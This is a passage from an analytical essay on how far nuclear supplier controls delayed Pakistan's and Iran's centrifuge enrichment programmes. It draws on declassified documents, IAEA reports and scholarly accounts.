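Iraq is harder to classify. It spent roughly a billion dollars on nuclear weapons work over nearly a decade and produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. Hymans blames the leadership. Iraq's scientists were enthusiastic when Saddam ordered a weapon after Israel bombed the country's unfinished reactor, but years of distrustful and domineering management wore down their enthusiasm. Supplier controls may also have contributed. Hymans writes that the programme became "abjectly dependent on unreliable and exploitative foreign suppliers",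 and buyers end up with such suppliers when reputable firms refuse to sell to them.

Immediately after invading Kuwait, Iraq tried to make a single bomb within a few months from highly enriched uranium that France and Russia had already supplied for other purposes. It needed no centrifuges for this, but the effort still ran into technical problems and made almost no progress. Although a few months is a short trial, and a bomb needs other difficult components besides its uranium, the failure suggests that free access to centrifuge parts would not have brought Iraq a weapon much sooner.

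Hymans counts seventeen nuclear weapons projects that had a clear commitment from the highest political level. The seven earliest all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten later ones, three had succeeded by the time he wrote, and those three took about seventeen years. The extra ten years may not be due to export controls.

Hymans rejects that reading because inspections and export bans were weak until after the Gulf War, and the slowdown was already evident by then. The long gap in the NSG's meetings supports him. He argues that projects slowed because most of the early ones belonged to states whose leaders let scientists and engineers run their own work, while most later ones belonged to states where a ruler could interfere at will. Lack of money does not explain the pattern, since the countries that failed were on average richer than the ones that succeeded.

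Hymans's argument has gaps. Three successes are too few for a reliable average. Individual governments were also refusing sales in the 1970s and 1980s, even without a working suppliers' group, and the trigger list was in force. But Hymans has at least shown that a long programme is not evidence of effective controls, and anyone who attributes ten years of delay to the controls has to address his rival explanation first.

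Hymans and Kemp agree that a state must be able to manage a research programme, but they disagree about how many can. Kemp expects poor institutions to stop only a small subset of future proliferators, while Hymans thinks they will slow or stop most developing countries that try. This affects what controls can achieve, because a missing part is more likely to hold up a well-run programme than a badly run one, which may not have used the part even if it had arrived.

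Kemp himself offers the counterargument that controls can make weak management worse. A state that cannot buy a finished component has to organise its manufacture, and a badly managed programme does this poorly. Libya fits the picture of unopened crates, but Iraq, which relied on German engineers, may fit Kemp's argument better. Hymans adds that badly managed programmes often make poor use of foreign goods and can even lose time trying to get them. Such programmes might not have been any quicker with open supply.

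### Announced targets and insiders' accounts

Governments sometimes announce how many centrifuges they will install and by when, so delay can be estimated from how far the programme falls short of the plan. The plan reflects what the programme's leaders intended, which they know better than any foreign forecaster. But leaders may set a target high to impress a rival, or low so that their engineers can beat it. Planners who expect suppliers to refuse orders will also have allowed time for this, so a programme can meet its target exactly even though refusals delayed it by years.

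Measuring delay against a programme's original target date can mislead, as China's first bomb shows. Hymans describes China as diplomatically isolated, economically backward and in social turmoil, yet it exploded a device nine years after starting, three years ahead of its original target. By that measure, isolation would appear to have sped the programme up by three years. Hymans credits the project's manager, General Nie Rongzhen, who put technical skill above political reliability.

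Large industrial projects also run late when nobody is trying to stop them. The United States Enrichment Corporation planned a plant in Ohio with more than 11,000 centrifuges in 96 cascades. By January 2012, the National Security Archive notes, the plan had met significant technological and financial problems, even though it faced no foreign embargo. Before attributing a programme's delay to supplier controls, an analyst has to subtract the delay that a similar project would have had anyway. There is no agreed figure for this, and a single American plant is too little evidence to estimate one.

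Kemp's interviews with technical directors are valuable because insiders can in principle say what the programme was waiting for in a given month, which no outside method can establish. But the witnesses have their own interests. An engineer who is proud of a home-made rotor may remember the embargo as a minor problem, while a manager who missed every deadline has reason to remember it as a severe one. Officials in supplier states tend to report that their policy worked, except when they want a stricter one.

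Some insiders are wrong. After the Second World War, President Juan Perón of Argentina gave the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter a laboratory on an island in the Andes to develop controlled nuclear fusion. Four years later Richter told him that it had worked, and Perón announced it to the world. Richter had misread his own experiment, and Perón, though he may have been sincere, was in no position to know.

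Testimony is most useful when it goes against the speaker's interest or is specific enough to check. An analyst learns very little from a general claim that sanctions delayed a programme by years. If an official says that finished casings stood idle from one month to another for want of a particular magnet, the analyst can compare that statement with shipping records and with what inspectors saw. Inventories are better evidence than testimony. For example, the unopened crates in Libya are better evidence of why that programme was late than any official's recollection.

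### What else slows a programme

Politics may be the largest of the other causes. Volpe (2015) observes in *Proliferation Persuasion* that, over five decades, states with the technical capacity to make nuclear weapons have tended to delay using it or to forgo it. A government may halt enrichment during negotiations or hold its number of centrifuges steady to avoid an attack. A deliberate pause looks the same as a shortage of parts on a graph of installed centrifuges. To tell them apart, analysts need to know whether the workshops kept making components during the pause. If they did, parts were probably not the constraint.

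A programme may also be slow because its scientists hold back. Josip Broz Tito ordered his scientists, many of whom had trained in leading Western laboratories, to build a bomb for Yugoslavia, but the programme withered. According to Hymans, thousands of Yugoslav scientists and engineers left for jobs in the West, including key members of the nuclear programme, and some of those who stayed worked to restrain the regime's ambitions. Hymans suspects that reluctance among the best scientists also slowed Iran, though he calls the evidence circumstantial. Outsiders have difficulty telling whether a programme is held up by reluctant scientists or by a shortage of materials such as steel.

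The effects of sabotage and military attack are harder to separate from those of export controls, because each can lengthen the delay the other causes. Suppose saboteurs wreck a thousand machines. The programme may recover in six months if it can buy replacement parts freely, but may need two years if it has to make them itself. Controls alone might have caused no delay, because the programme already had its machines, so the extra eighteen months can't be divided fairly between the sabotage and the controls. Attacks can also help a programme. Hymans cites reports that after the killing of an Iranian chemical engineer, Mostafa Ahmadi-Roshan, many students at leading universities in Iran switched to nuclear subjects.

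The length of a delay also depends on how seriously suppliers enforced their own rules. The National Security Archive describes the effort by the United States and its allies to stop or slow Pakistan's programme as half-hearted, because Cold War priorities came first. A short delay under weak enforcement is poor evidence of how long strict enforcement would delay a programme. Analysts cannot simply scale the figure up, because stricter enforcement may give a buyer more reason to make the part at home.

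Controls can also delay a programme indirectly, in ways that no refused shipment accounts for. Lisa Langdon Koch's *Frustration and Delay* (2019) is associated with the case for taking these effects seriously, and its subtitle calls them "the secondary effects of supply-side proliferation controls". A programme that expects refusals may choose a less productive machine from the start, or spend its best engineers' time on purchasing, and neither choice shows up as a shortage. Indirect effects can also speed a programme up. A volume edited by Herzog, Arceneaux and Petrovics includes a chapter by Daniel Salisbury on the underappreciated costs and unintended consequences of supply-side measures. A refusal that leads a state to build its own factory may delay its first plant by two years but save time on the second.

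The length of a delay is also a poor guide to its value, which depends on what happens in the meantime. In the invented example, the control delayed the plant by one year, from year 6 to year 7. If the government falls or signs an agreement to stop during that year, the plant never opens and the delay becomes a denial. Otherwise, the state has its plant in year 7, along with a workshop that can make the part.

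## Pakistan's enrichment programme from 1975

Pakistan decided in November 1974, six months after India's nuclear test, to build a gas centrifuge plant. About ten years later it had enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. For roughly the first four of those years, export controls did not cover most of the goods it was buying. After that, a few governments refused sales, usually one item at a time. The programme is therefore evidence of how much late and patchy controls can delay a state with good designs but weak industry.

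### From stolen designs to a first cascade

A. Q. Khan passed Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan in 1974 and left the Netherlands in 1975 to run the project at home, as Stewart recounts. Dutch officials suspected him of spying that year. Their suspicions may have offered the best chance to stop the programme early, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), a collection of declassified American documents with commentary.

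In 1976 Khan took charge of new laboratories at Kahuta, near Rawalpindi. The Nuclear Museum describes them as mostly independent of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission. General Muhammad Zia ul-Haq seized power the following year and the army took control of the nuclear programme, but the work at Kahuta continued. Hymans's argument about management suggests that the laboratories' independence helped, and it may be one reason why Pakistan's programme did not fail as Libya's and Iraq's did.

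Pakistan bought what it needed through Khan's contacts among the firms that supplied Urenco. Many of the goods were dual-use items, which no export control list yet covered. *Exploring Uranium Resource Constraints on Fissile Material Production in Pakistan* (Mian, Nayyar and Rajaraman, 2009) gives the clearest dates for what followed. A prototype first separated uranium isotopes in June 1978, and by early 1979 Kahuta had a cascade of 54 machines. Pakistan took three and a half years to get from decision to first separation, which is quick for a country that Union Carbide had put in its least capable class.

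Pakistan still had little uranium to feed into the machines. The mill at its first uranium mine started up in 1978 on an experimental scale, producing less than 200 kg a year. A plant that leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste needs about 218 kg of natural uranium for each kilogram enriched to 90 per cent, so the mill could have supported less than a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium a year. Pakistan also bought uranium from Niger, but under international inspection. Output from its own mines reached an estimated 23 tons in 1980. A uranium hexafluoride plant that a German company had contracted to build apparently began operating the same year.

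Pakistan therefore could not have run a large enrichment plant before 1980, even with every centrifuge in place. In the earlier formula, r was no earlier than 1980, so a shortage of centrifuge parts that ended before then might not have delayed the plant.

### Two years to control an inverter

Centrifuge motors need alternating current at a much higher frequency than the mains supplies, and a frequency converter, or inverter, provides it. Craig (2014), in *The United Kingdom, the United States, and Nuclear Proliferation in South Asia*, uses British files to show how long it took to control this item. Late in 1976, British officials learned that a factory in Swindon was about to win a Pakistani order for inverters, placed through a West German firm. They asked the West German government to look into it. About nine months later, in September 1977, it replied that German export law did not cover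 goods made in Britain. The first inverters left for Pakistan at about that time. Britain's controls came into force on 9 November 1978, about two years after officials learned of the order.

The government delayed even though experts at the Ministry of Defence concluded in October 1977 that the inverters could only be for centrifuges, and that the full order could drive enough of them to produce uranium for ten or more weapons a year. Government lawyers found no firm basis for stopping the sale, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list did not clearly cover inverters, and the manufacturer might have claimed compensation. The group had also stopped meeting by then.

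The United States was even slower to recognise the enrichment programme. By early October 1977, a British official had told an American counterpart about the order over dinner in Vienna. In April 1978 the State Department was still replying that American intelligence had no evidence of a Pakistani enrichment effort. American analysts had assumed since 1974 that Pakistan would take the plutonium route, and they interpreted the evidence in light of that assumption.

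By then the same factory had received a second enquiry, worth £2 million. Britain stopped that sale, but probably too late to make much difference, since Pakistan soon learned to copy the inverters it already had. According to an archive's summary of a 1978 Foreign Office file, *Pages 75-80 from FCO 372113* (2023), British officials had recognised that Pakistan had the technology to make inverters and thought delay might be the best they could achieve.

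Inverters were also a poor chokepoint because so many countries could make them. Britain's list of governments to approach included five whose firms it believed made suitable inverters and six whose firms probably could. Stewart found that Britain put Pakistan in a third group, of countries that could make inverters if they wished.

### Three hundred protests

In November 1978 Britain and the United States began asking other suppliers to refuse Pakistan's orders. The American requests were démarches, or formal diplomatic representations, and the National Security Archive (2011) counts about 300 of them by August 1981. In a secret report that month, Richard Williamson of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote that they were meant to exploit Pakistan's shortage of engineers and managers, cut it off from the industry of more advanced countries, and delay the programme by forcing Pakistan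 to make parts for itself. Washington thus did not regard home production as a sign that the policy had failed.

Williamson judged the campaign "relatively successful", especially against enrichment. France had stopped a supply of bellows, but only after 1,000 had gone through, and Switzerland had stopped a supply of rotors. West Germany had halted exports of inverters after repeated American requests. But Williamson worked for an agency that wrote the démarches, and his examples of failed purchases don't show what Pakistan did next.

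Pakistan very probably made more bellows or found another seller within about five years of the French refusal. Mian and colleagues report that in 1986 outsiders believed about 1,000 centrifuges were operating at Kahuta. Every machine of the types Pakistan used needs at least one bellows, and crashed machines need replacements, so the French shipment would hardly have been enough.

Several governments cooperated reluctantly. A West German diplomat told the Americans that his country's export controls were "more than adequate", although Pakistan had already made significant purchases there. Swedish officials worried about controlling goods that were not on any agreed list. In November 1979, President Carter's envoy Gerard Smith urged senior British, French, Dutch and West German officials to take a harder line, but found "little enthusiasm".

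Stronger measures would have cost much more. According to *Pakistan's Nuclear Programme*, a March 1979 paper from Britain's Cabinet Ministerial Group on Nuclear Non-Proliferation, a trade embargo by Britain alone would be ineffective and could threaten up to 8,000 British jobs. The paper also estimated that donors might have to offer Pakistan an extra $500 million to $1 billion a year for five to ten years to persuade it to give up the programme. In Washington, two assistant secretaries of state proposed a package of $290 million for a single year, and their superiors rejected it.

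Controls on parts were cheap by comparison, which helps explain why governments relied on them. Even so, Britain was strict only when little money was at stake. Craig contrasts the inverter order, which ministers were willing to lose, with the sale of Jaguar strike aircraft to India, which was worth billions of pounds. Britain went ahead with that sale even though American officials warned that it would make Pakistan more determined to get a bomb.

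The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979, as its law required when a country imported enrichment equipment without safeguards. Eight months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan's help. Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". CIA analysts reported that Pakistani officials now thought Washington was "reconciled to a Pakistani nuclear weapons capability".

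Ronald Reagan's administration protested privately. In July 1982 it sent General Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia with intelligence about a new surge of secret purchasing. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, one concern was that publicity could endanger American aid to Pakistan, a key partner in the Afghan war. Successive administrations waived the laws that would have cut off this aid, and sanctions came only in 1990, the year after Soviet troops left Afghanistan.

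For several years, the United States was giving Pakistan aid while asking other countries not to sell it centrifuge parts. A real threat to cut off the aid probably would not have stopped the programme. American officials had concluded in March 1979 that sanctions alone would not change Zia's mind. The ambassador in Islamabad, Arthur Hummel, thought supplier controls would only "buy time".

### When Pakistan had weapon-grade uranium

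Khan and the American government gave different accounts of when Kahuta succeeded. Khan claimed that Pakistan had enriched uranium to a few per cent by 1980 and to weapon grade by 1982, and had enough for a nuclear test by 1984. The State Department wrote in a 1983 briefing paper that Pakistan had "not yet produced significant quantities of enriched uranium".

Both accounts could be right. Mian and colleagues presume that Khan's early successes involved small samples, and a laboratory can enrich a few grams of uranium to 90 per cent years before a plant makes enough for a bomb. Khan also had strong reason to date his success early, and an administration that wanted to continue aid had some reason to doubt his claim.

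To reconcile the reports, Mian and colleagues propose that Pakistan had no substantial capacity until about 1982. They assume a capacity of roughly 3,000 SWU a year from 1983 to 1985, enough for about 20 kg of highly enriched uranium annually, rising to between 9,000 and 15,000 SWU a year by 1990. A simple bomb needs about 25 kg, so on these figures Kahuta had made enough for one during 1984, though that date could be wrong by a year or two in either direction. If capacity grew at the higher rate, total production would have reached roughly 115 to 130 kg by the end of 1987, which fits reports in 1988 that Pakistan had enough for four to six weapons.

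Pakistan may have had bomb material sooner, because China apparently supplied 50 kg of highly enriched uranium in 1982, enough for about two weapons. China also apparently sent 15 tons of uranium hexafluoride, which would have fed Kahuta for about two years at the early rate of production. Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009) describes the hexafluoride as part of an exchange in which Pakistan helped with China's lagging enrichment programme. China did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in late 1978 the State Department believed it would not help Pakistan get a bomb.

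The date of Pakistan's first nuclear tests is a poor guide to how fast its enrichment programme progressed. Khan said Pakistan hoped to test by 1986, but it waited until 28 May 1998, when it set off five explosions about two weeks after new Indian tests. It waited mostly for political reasons, not because it lacked uranium.

Pakistan also interrupted production for political reasons. It stopped making highly enriched uranium in mid-1989, before Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto visited the United States, and resumed by the spring of 1990. In 1991 it announced an indefinite halt, hoping to get sanctions lifted. Khan later denied that production had stopped, but American officials said their intelligence confirmed the halt. Pakistan seems to have kept working on additional enrichment capacity during the halt, so a shortage of parts probably did not cause it.

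Pakistan also lost less than seven years of production to the halt, because Kahuta went on enriching uranium to a low level, perhaps 5 per cent. Reaching that level takes about 70 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent enrichment. Mian and colleagues estimate that Pakistan could have turned the accumulated stock into about 750 kg of highly enriched uranium by 2001.

### Steel rotors and home production

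Pakistan began with the P-1, a Dutch design with aluminium rotors, which Iran later copied as the IR-1. Pakistan apparently had trouble running this machine in large cascades. According to one 1986 report, Kahuta's two main halls held about 7,000 centrifuges, but only about 1,000 were believed to be working. Pakistan had better results with the P-2, a German design with maraging steel rotors. It was mass-producing the P-2 by the mid-1980s and cut back its use of the P-1 at about that time.

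The change to maraging steel should have made Pakistan more vulnerable to controls, since far fewer firms make it than aluminium. Mian and colleagues state that Pakistan developed the ability to produce maraging steel and some other centrifuge components at home, but give no date. In 1987 American prosecutors charged Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani-born Canadian, over an attempt to buy 25 tons of maraging steel in the United States for Pakistan. Two or three years after mass production of steel rotors began, the programme apparently still wanted foreign steel badly enough to risk an arrest and a public scandal in a country that was giving Pakistan aid.

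The case does not prove that Pakistan could not make maraging steel, since buying it may have been quicker. Pakistan might have been making small quantities, or steel of uneven quality, and buying more to keep the rotor workshop supplied. But the purchase would have made little sense if home production had been plentiful and reliable in 1987. Kahuta had also obtained enough steel from somewhere to start mass production, so the controls had not blocked its supply altogether.

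Pakistan kept buying other components, including ring magnets from China in 1995, two decades after Khan returned. By then it had made thousands of centrifuges. Domestic production seems to have reduced Pakistan's dependence on foreign suppliers without ending it.

Pakistan's civil nuclear power station offers a better-dated example of replacing a refused import. Canada had supplied the reactor, near Karachi, and its fuel, but stopped supplying fuel after India's 1974 test, when Pakistan would not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan produced its first test fuel bundle in 1978, so this step took at most four years. But one test bundle was not enough to run the reactor, and the refusal still did harm. In March 1979, when Pakistan was close to making its own fuel, British officials noted that shortages of parts, heavy water and fuel had severely curtailed the reactor's operation.

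Together with the inverters and bellows, this suggests that Pakistan needed from a year or two to five years to get round the refusal of a single item. Maraging steel has no comparable figure because the date of the first usable home-made batch is missing. These figures estimate w, not the delay to the whole programme.

### What officials expected

American and British forecasts of when Pakistan would succeed are unusually well documented. The American forecasts in the table come from documents the National Security Archive published in 2010.

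| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| August 1974 | US intelligence | No nuclear weapons before 1980, and only with extensive foreign help |
| December 1975 | US intelligence | A plutonium device as early as 1978, given a reprocessing plant |
| April 1978 | CIA | Even a crude device "many years away", perhaps a decade or longer |
| January 1979 | US intelligence | A centrifuge plant producing enriched uranium possibly by 1982 |
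| March 1979 | US interagency group | Enough highly enriched uranium for a test by 1983, more likely 1984 |
| March 1979 | British officials | Material for a first explosion by about 1982, or some years later, especially if refusals worked |

If the outcome was 1984, Pakistan was six years later than forecast in December 1975 and at least four years earlier than forecast in April 1978. Both forecasts assumed that Pakistan would use plutonium. Khan's team was within two months of separating uranium isotopes when the second was made, and that forecast also reflected a mistaken belief that Zia gave the nuclear programme a fairly low priority. The gap between either forecast and the outcome is therefore a measure of intelligence failure rather than of delay.

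The 1979 forecasts are more useful because analysts knew about the centrifuges by then. The American estimate made that March, which gave 1984 as the date, was almost exactly right for the uranium, though no test followed. It probably made little allowance for the controls, since American analysts had written in January that they would only "marginally complicate" the programme. Taken alone, the estimate's accuracy therefore suggests that the controls caused little delay.

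It may still have been accurate partly by luck, because two errors may have roughly cancelled out. Pakistan lacked the designs that the Dutch had developed to stop the rotors from vibrating excessively and crashing, so Khan's team had to solve that problem itself. American analysts overlooked this serious obstacle, believing in January that Pakistan had probably acquired all the critical technology. They also could not have known about the hexafluoride that China would apparently supply three years later.

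The British forecast comes closest to a real comparison because it allowed for the controls working. Officials expected Pakistan to have material by about 1982, but thought that successfully denying it equipment and expertise could delay this by some years. Kahuta was about two years later than the 1982 date.

### How much delay to assign to the controls

The controls cannot account for all of those two years. The British date of 1982 was for what "could be available", so some slippage was likely even without them. Pakistan must also have lost some of the time to the vibration problem, which came from incomplete designs. Better imported parts might have eased that problem but would not have removed it. But Chinese help may have hidden some delay by supplying feed that Pakistan would otherwise have had to produce.

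Together, the controls probably delayed Kahuta's first bomb's worth of uranium by about a year or two, though the delay could have been anywhere from zero to three years. A much longer delay is hard to fit between the first serious refusals, in November 1978, and 1984, because Pakistan spent much of that time learning to run cascades. If China's 50 kg arrived in 1982 as reported, the controls may not have delayed Pakistan's first access to bomb material at all.

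The controls may have done more to limit the size and reliability of the plant. If the 1986 report was right, about six of every seven machines at Kahuta were idle. Poor home-made parts could explain this, as could the incomplete designs, and the surviving figures do not separate the two effects. It is also unclear whether the controls limited the plant's size. According to reports from the late 1980s, Pakistan planned to install 2,000 to 3,000 centrifuges at Kahuta, and an American official said that about 3,000 were operating by 1991. Pakistan seems to have reached its target, although its planners may have set a modest one because they expected refusals.

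Denial worked much better against plutonium than against enrichment. In March 1979 American officials thought Pakistan could have enough plutonium for one device by 1982. France had cancelled the reprocessing plant in 1978, leaving what one later account called an "empty shell", and the building stayed that way for decades. Pakistan's own plutonium production reactor started up only in 1998, and the first signs that its fuel was being reprocessed came in 2000.

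Pakistan had less reason to hurry with plutonium once enrichment was working, so the controls do not account for the whole eighteen years. But the reprocessing plant was also easier to block, because it was one large project that depended on one supplier, whose government could cancel it with a single decision. A centrifuge plant needs thousands of small parts, which Pakistan could order from many firms in several countries.

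### If the 1992 list had existed in 1976

The dual-use list of 1992 covers frequency converters. If it had been in force in late 1976, the Swindon factory would have needed a licence, and Britain would have had about nine months to refuse one. West Germany would have found it harder to disclaim responsibility. Under the rules on notifying refusals, the other members would have heard about the case in 1977, a year before Britain began its round of approaches.

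Suppose Pakistan had needed two years from late 1977 to make its own inverters. It would have had them by late 1979, and the wait would probably have delayed useful production. Khan's team learned to operate centrifuges on the first cascades, which could not run without inverters. It started its 54-machine cascade in early 1979 and then needed about four years to reach useful production, so most of the time lost by starting later would probably have carried through to the end. If hexafluoride supply was the main constraint instead, the large plant would have lost no time, because the inverters would have been ready just before the hexafluoride plant began work. This fits the record less well, because Kahuta had more trouble with cascades than with feed.

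An earlier list might therefore have added another year or two to the delay if governments had been willing to use it, which is uncertain. West German officials believed in September 1977 that the inverters were for a centrifuge plant but still declined to act. American intelligence did not accept that Pakistan was pursuing enrichment until 1978, so an American licensing officer would have had little reason to suspect an order before then.

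The list also could not have recovered the designs Khan had already taken, or bound China, which did not join the Nuclear Suppliers Group until 2004. It would have helped most in the year before September 1977, when Pakistan had no British inverters to copy and had not yet run a centrifuge successfully.

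## Iran's first centrifuge, from drawings to mass production

Iran began with the same centrifuge as Pakistan, the P-1, and bought it from the network of A. Q. Khan, who had built Pakistan's plant. Pakistan separated isotopes three and a half years after deciding to try. Iran received the drawings in 1987, first put uranium gas into a centrifuge in 1999 and had no production plant until 2007. IAEA inspections, the best source of evidence on the programme, suggest that supplier controls do not explain most of those twenty years, although the controls tightened during that time.

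### From a handwritten offer to a working machine

Iran first tried to buy its nuclear industry openly. The Shah's government had signed contracts worth about $10 billion with Western suppliers, but they came to nothing after the 1979 revolution. In the mid-1980s Iran failed to find firms to finish its power station at Bushehr or states to sell it research reactors. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2007) records Iran's explanation that it turned to the black market because, apart from some Chinese technology, it could not get fuel-making plants abroad.

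The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran began searching the technical literature on centrifuges in 1985. In February 1987 its president wrote to the Prime Minister about acquiring the technology, which the Prime Minister endorsed within a week. That year A. Q. Khan's network made Iran a handwritten, one-page offer. According to papers that the IAEA (2006) sent to the UN Security Council, the offer covered a disassembled centrifuge, drawings for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 machines. Iran maintains that it took only drawings, specifications and some components of two centrifuges.

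Very little happened for the next six years. Iran says that only three researchers worked on the project until 1993, and that they never asked the network for help with technical problems. The IAEA compared this account with purchasing records and interviews with network members, and cautiously called it "not inconsistent" with its findings. Inspectors had found no sign of a larger early programme, but they could not rule one out.

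A second deal followed in the mid-1990s. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) describes two shipments, in March 1994 and July 1996, which brought a duplicate set of drawings and components for 500 machines. Libya had originally ordered most of these goods. Some components were poor, and in 1997 the network replaced bad bellows. It also gave Iran drawings of the better P-2 centrifuge as compensation. Iranian officials met the network thirteen times between 1994 and 1999, and their technical questions support Iran's statement that it was still struggling to make components and reliable machines.

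Iran says it assigned few people to the work until 1997 and brought in a university around 1998. It first fed gas into a centrifuge in 1999, and by 2002 it had done so with as many as 19 machines.

Some secondary accounts date the design's arrival much later than 1987. Georgia Tech's *Why the US Bombed a Bunch of Metal Tubes*, an explainer by a nuclear engineer, puts it in the late 1990s. Iran itself first told inspectors in 2003 that its work had begun only in 1997, using published information and computer models. The agency's experts concluded that Iran could not have reached the level they saw that way, and that August Iran admitted to the 1985 decision and the foreign drawings. The 1987 date has better support, because Iran later produced the letter to the Prime Minister, and the agency's interviews and procurement information were consistent with it.

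### From one cascade to 18,000 machines

In 2001 Iran started building two plants at Natanz, a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and a main plant for more than 50,000. An Iranian opposition group revealed the site in August 2002, and Iran acknowledged both plants in February 2003. By October 2003 it had nearly finished installing a cascade of 164 machines, which became its standard unit. It shut the cascade down in November under a suspension agreed with Britain, France and Germany.

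Iran only partly observed the suspension. According to Wood and colleagues, it resumed producing centrifuges in June 2004 and enriching uranium in January 2006. The first full cascade was ready in March 2006 and produced enriched uranium in April. The number of centrifuges then rose quickly.

| Date | IR-1 centrifuges |
|---|---|
| 2002 | Up to 19 fed with gas |
| April 2006 | 164, in one cascade |
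| November 2007 | 2,952, in 18 cascades at the main plant |
| Early 2012 | More than 9,500 operating |
| Summer 2013 | More than 18,000 installed |

Iran had more than 19,000 centrifuges at its peak, as is often quoted, but not all of them were IR-1s. Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program* (2023) counts more than 18,000 IR-1s and 1,300 machines of more advanced models, mostly the IR-2m. Iran's 2015 agreement with six powers allowed it to operate no more than 5,060 IR-1s.

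In early 2012 Iran's two largest plants also held about 8,300 empty centrifuge casings. These could be evidence of a shortage of rotors and bearings, which are much harder to make than casings, or Iran may have installed the casings first. Any shortage was brief, since by August 2013 the main plant held about 15,400 installed IR-1s, slightly more than the machines and empty casings of early 2012 combined.

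By then Iran also had more IR-1s than it was using. Only about 9,100 of those at the main plant were operating, and at Fordow, a smaller plant under a mountain, 4 of 16 cascades were enriching uranium. The surplus could reflect technical trouble or political caution during negotiations. In either case, a shortage of parts no longer limited the number of IR-1s operating.

### Where the twenty years went

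The periods below run from the first drawings to the first cascades in the main plant. The division between them is approximate because the causes of delay overlap, particularly in the 1990s.

| Period | Length | What mainly took the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 to 1993 | 6 years | Low priority |
| 1993 to 1997 | 4 years | Low priority, weak engineering and poor supplied parts |
| 1997 to 1999 | 2 years | Learning to make a reliable machine |
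| 1999 to late 2003 | 4 years | Buying materials, building the pilot plant and preparing the first cascade |
| November 2003 to January 2006 | 2 years | The diplomatic suspension |
| January 2006 to early 2007 | 1 year | Completing the first cascade and equipping the main plant |

Low priority best explains the slow progress of the first six years. Iran was at war with Iraq until 1988 and then had to recover. A government in a hurry would have assigned more than three researchers and probably bought more of what the network was offering. The NSG's dual-use rules did not yet exist. Export controls might still have contributed indirectly, since a government has less reason to fund a project if it doubts it can get the parts. However, there is no direct evidence that Iran's leaders reasoned this way.

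According to Iran Watch, senior officials approved the Amad Plan, a secret project to build five nuclear weapons by 2004, in the late 1990s. The project mainly lacked weapon-grade uranium or plutonium. At the IR-1's later rate of output, the one cascade Iran had nearly finished by late 2003 would have produced less than a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium a year. The programme was therefore far behind its target, though the target may never have been realistic.

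The poor parts delayed the programme by at most about three years, from the shipment of March 1994 to the replacement bellows of 1997. The actual delay was probably shorter, because so few people worked on the project before 1997 that good bellows might have gone unused. Supplier controls were responsible for some of the delay, since a buyer who has to use smugglers has little recourse when they send bad parts.

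Once Iran had new bellows and more staff, it needed about two years to get a centrifuge working. Union Carbide's small team had mastered a similar machine in 15 months, with the support of American industry. By that comparison, weak engineering delayed Iran by perhaps a year at this stage. It probably caused a longer delay before 1997, but that can't be separated from the effect of having too few staff.

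After the successful tests, Iran bought vacuum equipment, maraging steel and high-strength aluminium abroad. The dual-use rules did not stop these purchases, though they may have slowed them. Pakistan went from first separation to a cascade of 54 machines in under a year. Iran took about four years to get close to its cascade of 164, but it was building a much larger plant at the same time.

The suspension is easier to put dates on than the other causes of delay. As of late 2004, Iran's main plant was due to start receiving centrifuges in early 2005, once tests at the pilot plant had confirmed the design. *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021) reports that the plant had two complete cascades by early 2007. This suggests a delay of about two years, or somewhat less if the schedule would have slipped anyway. Some work continued during the suspension, so the programme was better prepared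 at the end of it than at the start.

### The missing uranium hexafluoride

A centrifuge plant also needs uranium hexafluoride gas to enrich, and Iran had very little until well after its first centrifuge worked. In 1991 it imported a ton from China, enough for about three kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. China was also to build a conversion plant at Isfahan to make the gas on an industrial scale, but cancelled the contract in 1997 after an agreement with the United States. Iran kept the designs and built the plant itself. By June 2004 the plant had produced only 40 to 45 kg of the gas.

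Even with thousands of finished centrifuges, then, Iran could not have run a large plant before about 2005, because the other things it needed were not ready until then. The centrifuge work therefore had years of slack, and a part that arrived in 1997 instead of 1994 might not have delayed the main plant. The slack is not certain, because Iran might have tried to finish the conversion plant sooner if the centrifuges had been ready.

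Controls on centrifuge parts probably account for between zero and four of the twenty years. The upper figure applies if the bad bellows delayed the programme by the full three years and buying materials secretly added another. A figure near the lower end is more likely because the schedule had slack.

The refusal to supply whole plants may have mattered more. Besides the cancelled conversion plant, Iran Watch describes a 1995 agreement under which Russia might have supplied a complete enrichment plant, but American pressure prevented this. A Russian plant would presumably have come with inspectors, but it could have given Iran an enrichment industry years earlier. American diplomats had to persuade only one government, as with the reprocessing plant that France withheld from Pakistan.

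### What Iran bought and what it learned to make

Iran admitted to importing about 2,000 centrifuge components and some sub-assemblies. If that count is right, the components for 500 machines averaged no more than four per machine, so they cannot have been complete sets. Iran must have planned to make many of the remaining parts itself or buy them elsewhere. Voûte and Lincy also list reported imports of balancing machines, vacuum pumps and computer-controlled machine tools, which would help a workshop produce parts for years.

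By 2003 Iran was making centrifuge components in several workshops, most of them owned by military industrial organisations. Iran had first described its centrifuges as home-made, but inspectors' samples helped to distinguish domestic parts from imported ones. The domestic parts carried mainly traces of low-enriched uranium, while the imported ones also carried highly enriched uranium, which Iran said it had never produced. The traces also helped inspectors to link the imported parts to Pakistan.

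Home production moved Iran's dependence back a step, from finished parts to materials and machinery. The UN Panel of Experts' *Final Report* (2011) lists ten critical items for the enrichment programme, many of which were difficult for Iran to make. Two of the ten, carbon fibre and the machines that wind it, are for later centrifuges. The other eight are useful for the IR-1 or the plant around it:

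- maraging steel and high-strength aluminium
- flow-forming machines, which shape metal rotor tubes
- ring magnets, and magnetic alloy for the motors
- inverters
- sealed valves
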